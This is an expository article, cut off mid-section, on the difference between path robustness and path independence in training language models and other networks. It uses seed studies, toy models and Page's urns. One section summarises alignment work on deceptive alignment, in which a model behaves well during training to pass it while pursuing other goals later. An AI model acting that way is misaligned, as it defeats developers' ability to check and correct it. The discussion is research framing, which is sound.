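# Path robustness and path independence in training: why similar final policies do not show that the training path is irrelevant

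## How a training run produces a policy, and what can vary along the way

A procedure for training a machine-learning model is path-robust if repeated runs of it produce similar models. It is path-independent if the result would stay the same had training taken another route, for instance with the same examples in a different order. The two properties are easy to confuse. If a developer trains a model three times and gets three near-copies, whether this shows that the details of training made little difference depends on which details differed between the runs.

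### Policies, losses and gradient steps

A policy is the rule a trained model uses to choose actions, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, and its actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) or, if a whole answer counts as one action, the possible answers.

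The policy of a neural network depends on its weights, which in a language model number in the millions or billions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. When a model learns from text, the loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

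$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(\theta_t; b_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $b_t$ is the batch, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which scales the update. The training path can therefore affect the final policy through the initial weights, the order of the batches, and the learning rate used for each batch.

The order of training batches can affect the final weights even in a very simple model. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and trains on two batches. The loss on batch A is half the squared distance of the weight from 1, and the loss on batch B is half the squared distance from 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves the weight halfway to the current batch's best value. Training on A then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then 1.75, while B then A moves it to 1.5 and then 1.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two orders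 end at 0.39 and 0.37, so small steps nearly remove the difference here. They do so less reliably in large networks, where the loss has many separate low regions. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) point out in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of how training depends on its own history, that changing the order of small steps can lead into a different region. Most optimisers, the algorithms that carry out the steps, also keep running averages of past gradients. If such an average decays by a factor of 0.99 per step, a gradient still has half its influence after about 69 steps.

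Developers usually raise the learning rate over the first steps (warm-up) and lower it towards the end (decay). In a recipe from *ArchSpace* (2026), warm-up takes 2,000 updates and the rate falls to a tenth of its peak over the last fifth of pretraining. The peak also varies between stages. For OLMo 2, an open language model, Lambert gives a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in later fine-tuning, thirty times less. Other things equal, an example moves the weights less during decay than it would have at the peak.

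Training also needs random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A computer generates them from a starting number, the random seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Two runs with the same seed can still differ slightly, because some operations on common hardware do not return exactly the same result every time. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. It holds the weights, but an exact restart also needs the optimiser's running averages. The *ArchSpace* recipe restores both when it moves from pretraining to a stage on longer texts.

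### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model usually goes through several training stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous one produced. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documented one such sequence in full, with the data and intermediate checkpoints released. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. It then trained on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and after that on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

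Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but usually counts only the answer tokens. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about this kind of training, mentions unit tests for code and exact-match checks as typical programs.

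Developers depart from this order quite freely. Ettinger and colleagues also ran RLVR on their base model without doing SFT first. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on a larger set, and reinforcement learning again. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages after pretraining. Its developers chose the starting checkpoint because the weights were public, their software supported the model, and the model was big enough to be realistic without needing too many machines. None of these reasons concerned how the checkpoint would affect the final policy.

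SFT trains a model to imitate answers that exist before the run begins. In RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers during training, and the developer supplies the prompts and the checking program. In a common version, the current policy samples several answers to a prompt, the program scores them, and the gradient step raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. Even a good answer earns no reward if the policy never samples it. The next round samples from the changed policy, so the data at step 500 depend on the 499 steps before it, and two runs with the same prompts in the same order can train on different answers.

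Without a constraint, this process can move a policy far from where it started, sometimes until it produces repeated or nonsensical text that happens to score well. A common safeguard is a reference policy, a fixed model that the new policy should stay close to. This is usually the SFT model, though it can be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. The KL penalty (named for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) discourages the new policy from moving away from the reference. To calculate it, the program takes answers generated by the current policy and compares how probable each one is under the two policies. The penalty is zero if the policies are identical and large if the current policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce. The developer decides how heavily the penalty counts against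 the reward.

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind in training from human feedback as of 2026. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples of large projects that leave it out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relays the argument for leaving it out, which is that a large departure from the initial model does no harm if the model reasons better as a result.

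### Chance features and chosen features

A training recipe is everything the developer fixes before a run starts: the data, the objective, the architecture, the curriculum (a deliberate order of training examples or tasks), the starting checkpoint and the schedule. Part of the recipe specifies what the model should learn and with what network. The rest describes the path the weights take from their initial values to their final ones.

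A training path has chance features and chosen features. Chance features depend on the seed or the hardware, so they differ from one run of a recipe to the next. The developer sets the chosen features, which are the same in every run of the recipe.

| Feature of the path | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | chance | The random values with which a pretraining run begins |
| Shuffling of data | chance | Which of two equally hard problems comes first |
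| Exploration noise | chance | Which answers the policy happens to sample in RLVR |
| Curriculum | chosen | The mathematics-heavy mix that Ettinger and colleagues kept for after pretraining |
| Order of stages | chosen | SFT before RLVR, or RLVR directly on the base model |
| Starting checkpoint | chosen | The public base model at the start of *Rufus-Air* |
| Learning-rate schedule | chosen | The 2,000-update warm-up in *ArchSpace* |
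| Reference policy | chosen | The SFT model, an earlier checkpoint, or none at all |

What a seed changes depends on the set-up. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) and *WinDOM* (2026) both report results over three seeds, but those seeds controlled different things. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, which studies models that process images and text, did not pass the seed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs used the same batches in the same order. In *WinDOM*, which trains models to locate items on a computer screen, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts a run used, the order of those prompts and the random draws used to sample answers.

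Chance effects in one training stage can also be shared by every run of the next, as when a developer fine-tunes a single pretrained checkpoint ten times. To measure how much this can matter, Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 copies of a small network on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each copy on a new task about angles. The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 on test questions that combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, a combination absent from the fine-tuning examples. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained copies with fourteen seeds each, accuracy varied much less between seeds of the same copy, except for copies near the boundary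 between failing and succeeding. Someone who used fourteen fine-tuning seeds on a single pretrained copy would probably have missed most of the variation. The network has only six layers and was trained on synthetic data, so the sevenfold range in accuracy may not carry over to large models.

Runs that differ only in chance features often end up close together. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found highly consistent pretraining across ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with some outlier runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied two of the chance features, initial weights and data order, separately in a model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. With five runs per setting, these figures are hardly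 distinguishable, but they suggest that either source alone can produce most of the spread.

Runs of the same recipe do not always agree, though. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one recipe for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The runs differed from each other by more than the effect of any change of data or recipe that the study tested. The share of responses missing the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. But all three models reasoned in Greek every time, so whether the runs agreed depends on the measure.

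### Ten seeds and one curriculum

Training runs that produce similar results usually have much in common. In *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning work, three outcome-only reinforcement-learning runs reached success rates between 46.8% and 48.8% on tasks like those in training. All three started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the paper presents the spread as a measure of variability in the reinforcement-learning stage only. The three runs in *WinDOM* also started from a single checkpoint, taken early in SFT. Their accuracies were within 0.9 percentage points of each other on the study's own test and within 0.6 and 0.4 points on two outside benchmarks. On every benchmark, models whose reinforcement learning started from a later SFT checkpoint differed from these three runs by more than the three differed from each other.

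Suppose a developer uses RLVR to train a model on mathematics problems, with a curriculum that runs from easy problems to hard ones. The developer launches ten runs from one SFT checkpoint, each with its own seed, so problems of equal difficulty come in a different order in each run and the model samples different answers. The ten resulting policies give the same final answer to 97 of every 100 test problems. Shuffling and sampling evidently made little difference to those answers under this recipe. But the easy problems came first in all ten runs, so the developer can't tell from these runs whether starting with the hard problems, or mixing the two, would have produced a similar policy.

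## Path robustness and path independence defined

Let $c$ stand for the chosen features of a training path, such as the curriculum and the starting checkpoint, and $w$ for its chance features, such as the shuffling of the data. The dataset, the objective and the architecture stay the same throughout. The final policy is then a function of $c$ and $w$:

$$\pi = F(c, w)$$

If $w$ includes the small hardware differences between runs with the same seed, $c$ and $w$ fully determine the policy. The developer with the ten mathematics runs has seen $F$ at ten values of $w$ but only one value of $c$.

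### The two definitions

Both definitions use a distance $d$ between policies. A simple choice for $d$ is the share of test problems on which two policies give different final answers. Any two of the ten mathematics policies agree on at least 97% of the problems, so $d$ is at most 0.03 for each pair.

A training procedure is path-robust at $c$ if two independent runs of it end close together on average:

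$$\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[\,d(F(c,w),\,F(c,w'))\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are the chance features of the two runs, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance that the researcher picks.

A training procedure is path-independent over a class of paths if any two paths in the class lead to nearly the same policy:

$$d(F(c,w),\,F(c',w')) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } c, c' \in C \text{ and } w, w' \in W$$

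$C$ is the set of chosen features under consideration, and $W$ is the set of chance features. The procedure is path-dependent over the class if at least two paths in the class end more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

A claim of path independence means little without a stated class of training paths. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of training stages: SFT alone, SFT then preference tuning, SFT then reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. SFT comes first in all five because it teaches the model an answer format that the later stages and the tests rely on. Even if all five had produced the same policy, we could not have concluded anything about training that begins with reinforcement learning.

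Path independence over a class implies path robustness within it. If the procedure is path-independent and $W$ contains every value the chance features can take, then for any $c$ in the class, no two runs end more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so their average distance is at most $\varepsilon$. A developer who finds that two runs of one recipe end more than $\varepsilon$ apart can therefore already rule out path independence.

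Path robustness does not imply path independence. If a procedure's final policy depends only on the curriculum, then $F(c,w) = F(c,w')$ for every pair of seeds, but $F(c,w) \ne F(c',w)$ for two different curricula. Runs with the same curriculum produce the same final policy, so the procedure is path-robust at every $c$ in the class, but it is still path-dependent over the class.

"Path robustness" is not an established term, and usage around it varies. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) presents a closely related measure of how much incidental aspects of training, such as data order or exploratory actions, make policies differ. *Learning to Choose* (2026) uses "permutation robustness" for a system that learns which analysis method to use and ends up with a consistent policy whichever method it has to try first. Since the experimenter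 sets the first method on purpose, this property is closer to path independence.

"Path independence" has other meanings too. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) study networks that repeat a computation until it settles. They call such a network path-independent if it settles in the same state from any initial state. This property concerns how a trained model processes an input, not how it was trained. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compare two "paths", steady learning and grokking. In grokking, a model suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They found that both paths led to the same features, though the networks could encode them with very different efficiency.

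### What a study of seeds measures

Let $Y$ be a number that describes the final policy, such as its accuracy. Suppose a researcher picks $c$ at random from the class and then trains with random $w$. The variance of $Y$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid c)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c])$$

The first term is the average variance among runs that share the same chosen features. The second is the variance of the run averages across different chosen features. A study of seeds measures only the first term, usually at one value of $c$. With one value, it has only one average, so it can't show how averages vary.

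An experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) can be used to quantify both terms. They took a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters and continued pretraining it for another 500 million tokens, on ordinary web text in one branch and on text about safety in another. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. Both branches then went through the same SFT and preference tuning. After SFT, they differed by only about a point on refusal of harmful requests, general capability and instruction following. But preference tuning lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The standard deviations of these drops across three seeds were 0.8 and 0.1.

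If both branches are equally likely, the first term is the average of $0.8^2$ and $0.1^2$, about 0.3. The averages lie 4.1 points either side of their midpoint, so the second term is $4.1^2$, or about 16.8. The choice of branch therefore accounts for about 98% of the variance. A researcher who had trained only the web branch would have reported a loss of 32.2 points, give or take 0.8, and would not have known that a different final stretch of pretraining could reduce it by a quarter. The three seeds applied to SFT, preference tuning and evaluation, so chance effects in the extra pretraining could have contributed to the gap between the branches.

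The split also depends on how often each path comes up. If 99 draws in 100 were web branches, the second term would fall to about 0.7, close to the first, although the gap between the branches would still be 8.2 points. The definition of path independence refers to every pair of paths in the class because a rare path can produce a very different result and still add almost nothing to the variance.

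A second term of zero doesn't establish path independence either. If one curriculum always gives an accuracy of 50% and another gives 0% or 100% with equal probability, their average accuracy is the same. Two policies can also have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

To compare two paths directly, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis label each final model by the researcher's intervention and the seed. They take the difference between two interventions under the same seed and average it over seeds. This average estimates the gap between two values of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c]$, which a study of seeds leaves out.

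### A model with two valleys

A model with a single weight $x$ is enough to show how runs can agree perfectly while the order of training decides the outcome. Let the loss in the main stage of training be

$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

This loss has two equally deep valleys, at $x = -1$ and $x = +1$, with a ridge between them at $x = 0$. With very small steps, gradient descent follows the equation

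$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{dL}{dx} = x - x^3$$

If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is positive and $x$ rises towards 1. If $x$ is above 1, it falls towards 1. Negative values move towards $-1$ in the same way, so the final value depends only on which side of the ridge $x$ is on when the main stage begins.

Before the main stage, the model has two warm-up lessons. Lesson A moves the weight $x$ halfway to −2, and lesson B moves it halfway to +2. Starting from 0, the weight goes to −1 and then, halfway from −1 to 2, to +0.5 if A comes first, and to +1 and then −0.5 if B comes first. Chance features add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 after the warm-up, so runs with A first begin the main stage at around 0.45 to 0.55.

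A run in the first order ends in the wrong valley only if the noise carries it ten standard deviations, which has a probability of less than $10^{-22}$. In practice, every run with A first ends at +1 and every run with B first ends at −1. If the two orders are equally likely, the first term of the variance is effectively 0 and the second is 1.

The runs also grow more alike as training continues. By $t = 2.5$ a typical run has moved from 0.5 to 0.99, and the spread between runs has shrunk from 0.05 to about 0.003. The slope that draws the runs together also keeps them in the valley that the warm-up selected. Training is therefore erasing only the part of its history that came from the noise, and the shrinking spread does not show that the rest is being erased.

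If the warm-up steps are smaller, so that each lesson moves $x$ only a tenth of the way to its target, the two orders leave $x$ at +0.02 and −0.02, and noise of 0.05 carries about a third of the runs over the ridge. The first term of the variance is then 0.90 and the second 0.10, so the outcome depends more on the seed and less on the order than it does with larger steps. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, illustrate this kind of sensitivity to the starting point with a ball on the peak of a gable roof. Large warm-up steps correspond to starting the ball well down one side.

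Many changes of order have a far smaller effect than this. In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), language models received the same warm-up examples in three orders: one kind first, the other kind first, and the two interleaved. Later in training, their overall perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 7.67, 7.70 and 7.69. The order with the lowest overall perplexity had the highest perplexity on web text, 41.42 against 41.28 for the reverse order. A researcher might well tolerate differences this small, and would then count the procedure as path-independent over those three orders, at least by this measure.

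### Orders, events and equilibria

Political scientists and economists used the term "path dependence" long before machine-learning researchers did. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) complained that the term had become a fashionable way to say that history matters, and gave formal definitions, using urns of coloured balls as examples.

In Page's terms, a process is path-dependent if the next outcome can depend on the order of past outcomes. If the next outcome depends on which outcomes occurred but not on their order, he calls the process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path". The Pólya urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. At each turn someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After three maroon draws and one brown, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown ones, whatever the order of the draws. Page pointed out that this urn, which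 social scientists had treated as the standard example of path dependence, is only phat-dependent.

An easy-to-hard curriculum might help because of its timing, or only because it gives the model more of some examples in total. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) tests this by comparing an easy-to-hard curriculum with its reverse and with a constant mixture, all with the same total exposure to each level of difficulty. Easy-to-hard training retained an advantage, so the result depended on when the model saw the examples. A path-independent procedure would have given the same result in all three cases.

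Page also separates outcome dependence, where the outcome at a given time depends on the past, from equilibrium dependence, where the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past. His Balancing urn works like the Pólya urn, except that the extra ball has the opposite colour to the one drawn. A maroon draw makes brown more likely next time, so individual draws depend on history. But the share of maroon balls always returns to one half, whereas in the Pólya urn it can settle at any value.

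Suppose someone forces the first ten draws to be maroon. The Pólya urn then holds eleven maroon balls and one brown, and its long-run share of maroon will average eleven twelfths. The Balancing urn holds one maroon ball and eleven brown, but its share of maroon still approaches one half. Nearly every training procedure is outcome-dependent, because the weights at step 500 depend on the batch at step 499. Path independence requires only that such effects fade before training ends.

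Page uses the Ergodic Theorem to say when history must stop affecting a process in the long run. If a process has a finite number of states, the rule for moving between them never changes, and it can get from any state to any other, then it has only one long-run distribution. The two-valley model breaks the last condition, since a run can't cross the ridge once the main stage has begun. Continuing noise would make crossings possible, but if it were strong enough to keep $x$ wandering by about 0.05 around the valley floor, the average wait for a crossing would be roughly $10^{22}$ units of time, compared with 2.5 to settle. Page warns that an equilibrium can take too long to reach to be a useful prediction. Learning-rate decay also breaks the condition that the rule never changes.

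Page judges real cases by imagining history running again. Electric cars at first outsold petrol cars, but he thinks the petrol engine would win almost every one of a million reruns, because petrol was easier to get to the rural population. He concludes that its victory was probably not path-dependent. This seems reasonable for a question about the histories that chance might have produced. In the terms used here, though, reruns from the same starting conditions would establish path robustness. They wouldn't show what would have happened if a government had electrified the countryside first, and a developer who sets a curriculum makes that kind of deliberate change to the path.

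### Path dependence in the alignment literature

The idea entered discussions of AI alignment in 2022 through *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger asked whether training would produce models that behave well only to get through training and pursue other goals later. During training, such a model would behave just like one that shared its developers' goals, so which one developers get depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

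Hubinger considered two views of inductive bias. With high path dependence, different training runs can produce very different models, so it matters what a model learns first and what each step makes easier to learn next. With low path dependence, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happens early on. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were plausible.

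His evidence for high path dependence came mostly from repeated runs. Copies of BERT, an early language model, generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and reinforcement learning with the same set-up sometimes worked and sometimes failed. These are failures of path robustness, so they count against path independence. His evidence for low path dependence included grokking, where a network eventually finds the exact algorithm for an arithmetic task after a long period of seemingly random behaviour. This evidence is weaker, because networks that all reach one algorithm under one training recipe might reach another under a different recipe.

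He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing random weights and keeping the networks that performed well. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities. Their paths differ about as much as possible, so this comparison is more relevant to path independence than comparing training runs with any number of different seeds.

Hubinger told a listener that high and low path dependence did not cover every case. Similar training processes might converge on the same result while early training dynamics still predict where a run will end. In the two-valley model, for example, all runs with the same order reach the same result, and the sign of $x$ after the warm-up predicts the final value.

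Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defined path dependence broadly as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training, including both seeds and deliberate changes. They divided it into eight properties, labelled A to H, and argued that these mattered for practical questions such as whether the result of a safety check midway through training would still hold at the end. The table applies each property to the two-valley model with large warm-up steps.

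| Property | What it asks | Two-valley model |
|---|---|---|
| A. Variance across runs | How much do final models differ between seeds? | Hardly at all within one order |
| B. Sensitivity to small changes in the set-up | Do slightly different implementations give different models? | No; moving lesson B's target from 2 to 1.9 changes no final value |
| C. Distinct clusters | Do final models form a few groups, or a spectrum? | Two groups, at −1 and +1 |
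| D. Stability of clusters | Does a run return to its group after a small nudge? | Yes, unless the nudge carries $x$ past 0 |
| E. Predictive power of the mid-training model | Can one foresee the final model by inspecting it midway? | Yes, from the sign of $x$ |
| F. Sensitivity to early interventions | Can a change early in training alter the final model? | Yes, swapping the lessons does |
| G. Survival of circuits | Do mechanisms learned early last until the end? | No counterpart in a model with one weight |
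| H. Closed-form inductive bias | Can one tell which final model is likelier without retracing training step by step? | No; the valleys have the same depth and shape |

Property A corresponds to path robustness. Property B concerns path independence over small changes to the set-up, and property F concerns path independence over early interventions. Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that all eight properties were correlated, perhaps through a "general factor of path dependence", but said they had no proof. In the two-valley model, A and B suggest low path dependence, while D, E, F and H suggest high path dependence. A toy model can't show whether the properties are correlated in real networks, but this one does show that researchers have to measure them separately.

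They also proposed a simpler version with two questions: how well do a model's properties in the middle of a run predict the final model, and how well does another run with slightly different settings predict it? If we place training on a single scale from low to high path dependence, we assume that when one kind of prediction works well, the other works badly. Hebbar and Hubinger were not sure of this. Both kinds of prediction work almost perfectly in the two-valley model, provided that the slightly different settings don't include a swap of the lessons.

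The comments on their post show that whether training counts as path-dependent depends on the definition. One commenter argued that nearly all random initialisations might lead to the same end state even though a simple intervention could redirect training to another. A second expected this too but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path made no difference across the runs the procedure would ordinarily produce. Robert Kirk doubted that machine learning as a whole could be called path-dependent or not, and thought the question made more sense for particular training processes. He added that low path dependence is hard to establish, because one would have to show that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Hubinger agreed that path dependence would probably vary between processes, and suggested treating it as something developers could try to change.

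### What counts as path and what counts as objective

The notation $F(c,w)$ assumes that the objective stays the same while the path changes, which is harder to arrange than it looks. If the reward counted as part of the path, hardly any useful procedure would be path-independent, because a different reward is supposed to produce a different policy. If every influence on the result counted as part of the objective, no path would be left to vary, and path independence would hold trivially.

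Data order is fairly clearly part of the path, since the examples and the loss on each stay the same. But one could also describe a curriculum as a changing objective that gives easy examples more weight at first. The comparison in *Curriculum Learning as Transport* avoids much of this difficulty by holding total exposure constant.

The content of a training stage is less clear. Lu and colleagues' web and safety branches were trained on different texts, so one might say they differed in content and not just in path. Lu and colleagues also trained two branches on the same web and safety texts in opposite orders, and found that the safety text protected refusal only if it came last. This comparison changes only the order, so it is better evidence of path dependence in the strict sense.

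Reference policies cause more trouble, because a KL penalty puts an earlier model inside the loss. Suppose a model with one weight has to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-r)^2$$

where 3 is the best value for the task and $r$ is the value in the reference model. The minimum is at $(3+r)/2$. With $r = 0$ a perfect optimiser ends at 1.5, and with $r = 1$ it ends at 2, wherever it starts. For a given $r$, this stage of training is path-independent. But $r$ came from an earlier stage, and a developer who had run that stage differently would have ended with a different model. Training as a whole is therefore path-dependent. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe two similar methods, which hold fine-tuning close to the pretrained weights, as ones that "bake history into the objective".

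Whether the reference policy is part of the path depends on how much of training the question covers. Someone comparing two optimisers for a single stage can reasonably treat the reference policy as part of the objective. But a test of whether the choice of SFT model affects the final policy has to let the reference policy change with the SFT model, as it would in an ordinary pipeline.

In reinforcement learning, even the data depend on the path. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) expresses the importance of stage order as

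$$\mathcal{U}_B(\mathcal{U}_A(\pi)) \ne \mathcal{U}_A(\mathcal{U}_B(\pi))$$

where $\mathcal{U}_A$ and $\mathcal{U}_B$ are the changes that two training stages make to a policy. Moving RLVR before SFT changes the answers it trains on, because the current policy writes them. A researcher can hold the prompts and the checking program constant across the two orders, but not the answers. Forcing the answers to match would remove part of the effect in question, since they differ only because the earlier training did.

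## When two final policies count as the same

Both definitions depend on the distance $d$, and so far $d$ has mostly been the share of test problems on which two policies give different final answers. Researchers also compare policies by their scores, behaviour on unusual inputs, internal computations and response to further training. Two policies can match on one of these measures and differ widely on another, so the choice of $d$ can decide whether a recipe counts as path-robust.

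| Standard | Two policies are the same if | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score | they do equally well on a test | which questions they get wrong |
| Equal choices in familiar situations | they choose alike on inputs like the training data | their choices on other inputs |
| Equal choices in altered situations | they still choose alike after someone changes the input | how the network arrives at the choice |
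| Equal internal mechanism | the networks compute their choices in the same way | how compactly the weights encode the computation |
| Equal response to further training | the same extra training changes them in the same way | their response to some other training |

### Equal scores, different mistakes

If two policies each answer a share $a$ of the questions correctly, where $a$ is at least one half, they can disagree on up to $2(1-a)$ of the questions. Two policies with 97% accuracy can disagree on up to 6% of them, and two with 76% accuracy on up to 48%.

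Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Most of this small spread came from which images happened to be in the test set. When Jordan split the test set in two, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so in that sense the runs were almost equally good.

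However, the networks made different mistakes. Whether a run got one image wrong had almost no bearing on whether it got another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, 60.7% classified another correctly, and 21.8% got both right, close to the 22.0% that independent errors would give. Each run behaves like a series of biased coin flips, one per image, and with 10,000 images the runs' totals are nearly equal. Jordan also found that the totals are no longer nearly equal when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

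### Familiar and altered inputs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

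On new examples of the familiar kind, the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two models with such scores could disagree on up to about 32% of the examples, but the average pair disagreed on only 6.9%. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526. By the first two standards in the table, these runs look very similar.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to catch a shortcut. A model that calls a sentence true whenever all its words appear in the other sentence will do well on most ordinary examples, but it will also conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Across the 100 models, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on swaps of this kind and from 4% to 76% on sentences with an added prepositional phrase. When the shortcut gave the right answer, every model scored between 93% and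 98%. The ordinary examples evidently did too little to separate the shortcut from an understanding of grammar, and small chance differences in training determined how much each model relied on the shortcut.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. They distinguish underspecification, which makes identically trained models fail in different ways, from flaws in the training data that make them all fail in the same way.

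One of their tests used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which differed only in the seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, it was only about twice as large as on ordinary photographs. But the models disagreed about those photographs far more than one could tell from their accuracy scores. The average pair gave different labels to 51% of them, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same categories.

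D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten models that detect eye disease from images of the retina. The models performed similarly on images from the cameras used in training, but their performance diverged on images from a camera type not used in training.

These models are small or old by current standards, but the result recurs in newer ones. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech model six times on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, starting from identical weights and changing only the seed. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

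With an eight-billion-parameter model, the two ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Ginjala and colleagues used only three seeds for this model, and three runs will usually span a narrower range than six, so these results may not mean that larger models vary less. Training on more, and more varied, data reduced the differences between seeds in how unequally the model served different groups of speakers, but three passes through the original 460 hours did not.

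An alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They used a verifier, a program that searches for a proof that no change to an image below a given size can alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of 100 test images for which the verifier finds a proof. Across the ten networks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points. Certified robustness at that size of change averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, finding frost in images of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

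The contrast comes partly from the experiment's design, because Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached a fixed accuracy. The verifier was also limited to five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't necessarily mean that a harmful change exists. But the choice of test images doesn't explain the differences between the digit networks, because networks with high certified robustness on 50 of the images also had it on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For the Mars networks the correlation was as low as 0.311, so the choice of images may explain more of their spread.

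### Ten agents in three Atari games

In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions help determine which situations it encounters, so two policies may never face the same situation unless a researcher puts them in it. Avery and colleagues did this with interventions, which change one or a few features of a game at a chosen moment. They defined 88 interventions for Space Invaders, where the player shoots descending enemies and hides behind shields. These included removing an enemy and moving the shields. They defined another 70 for Amidar, a maze game, and 39 for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks. A person could easily have kept playing after any of these changes.

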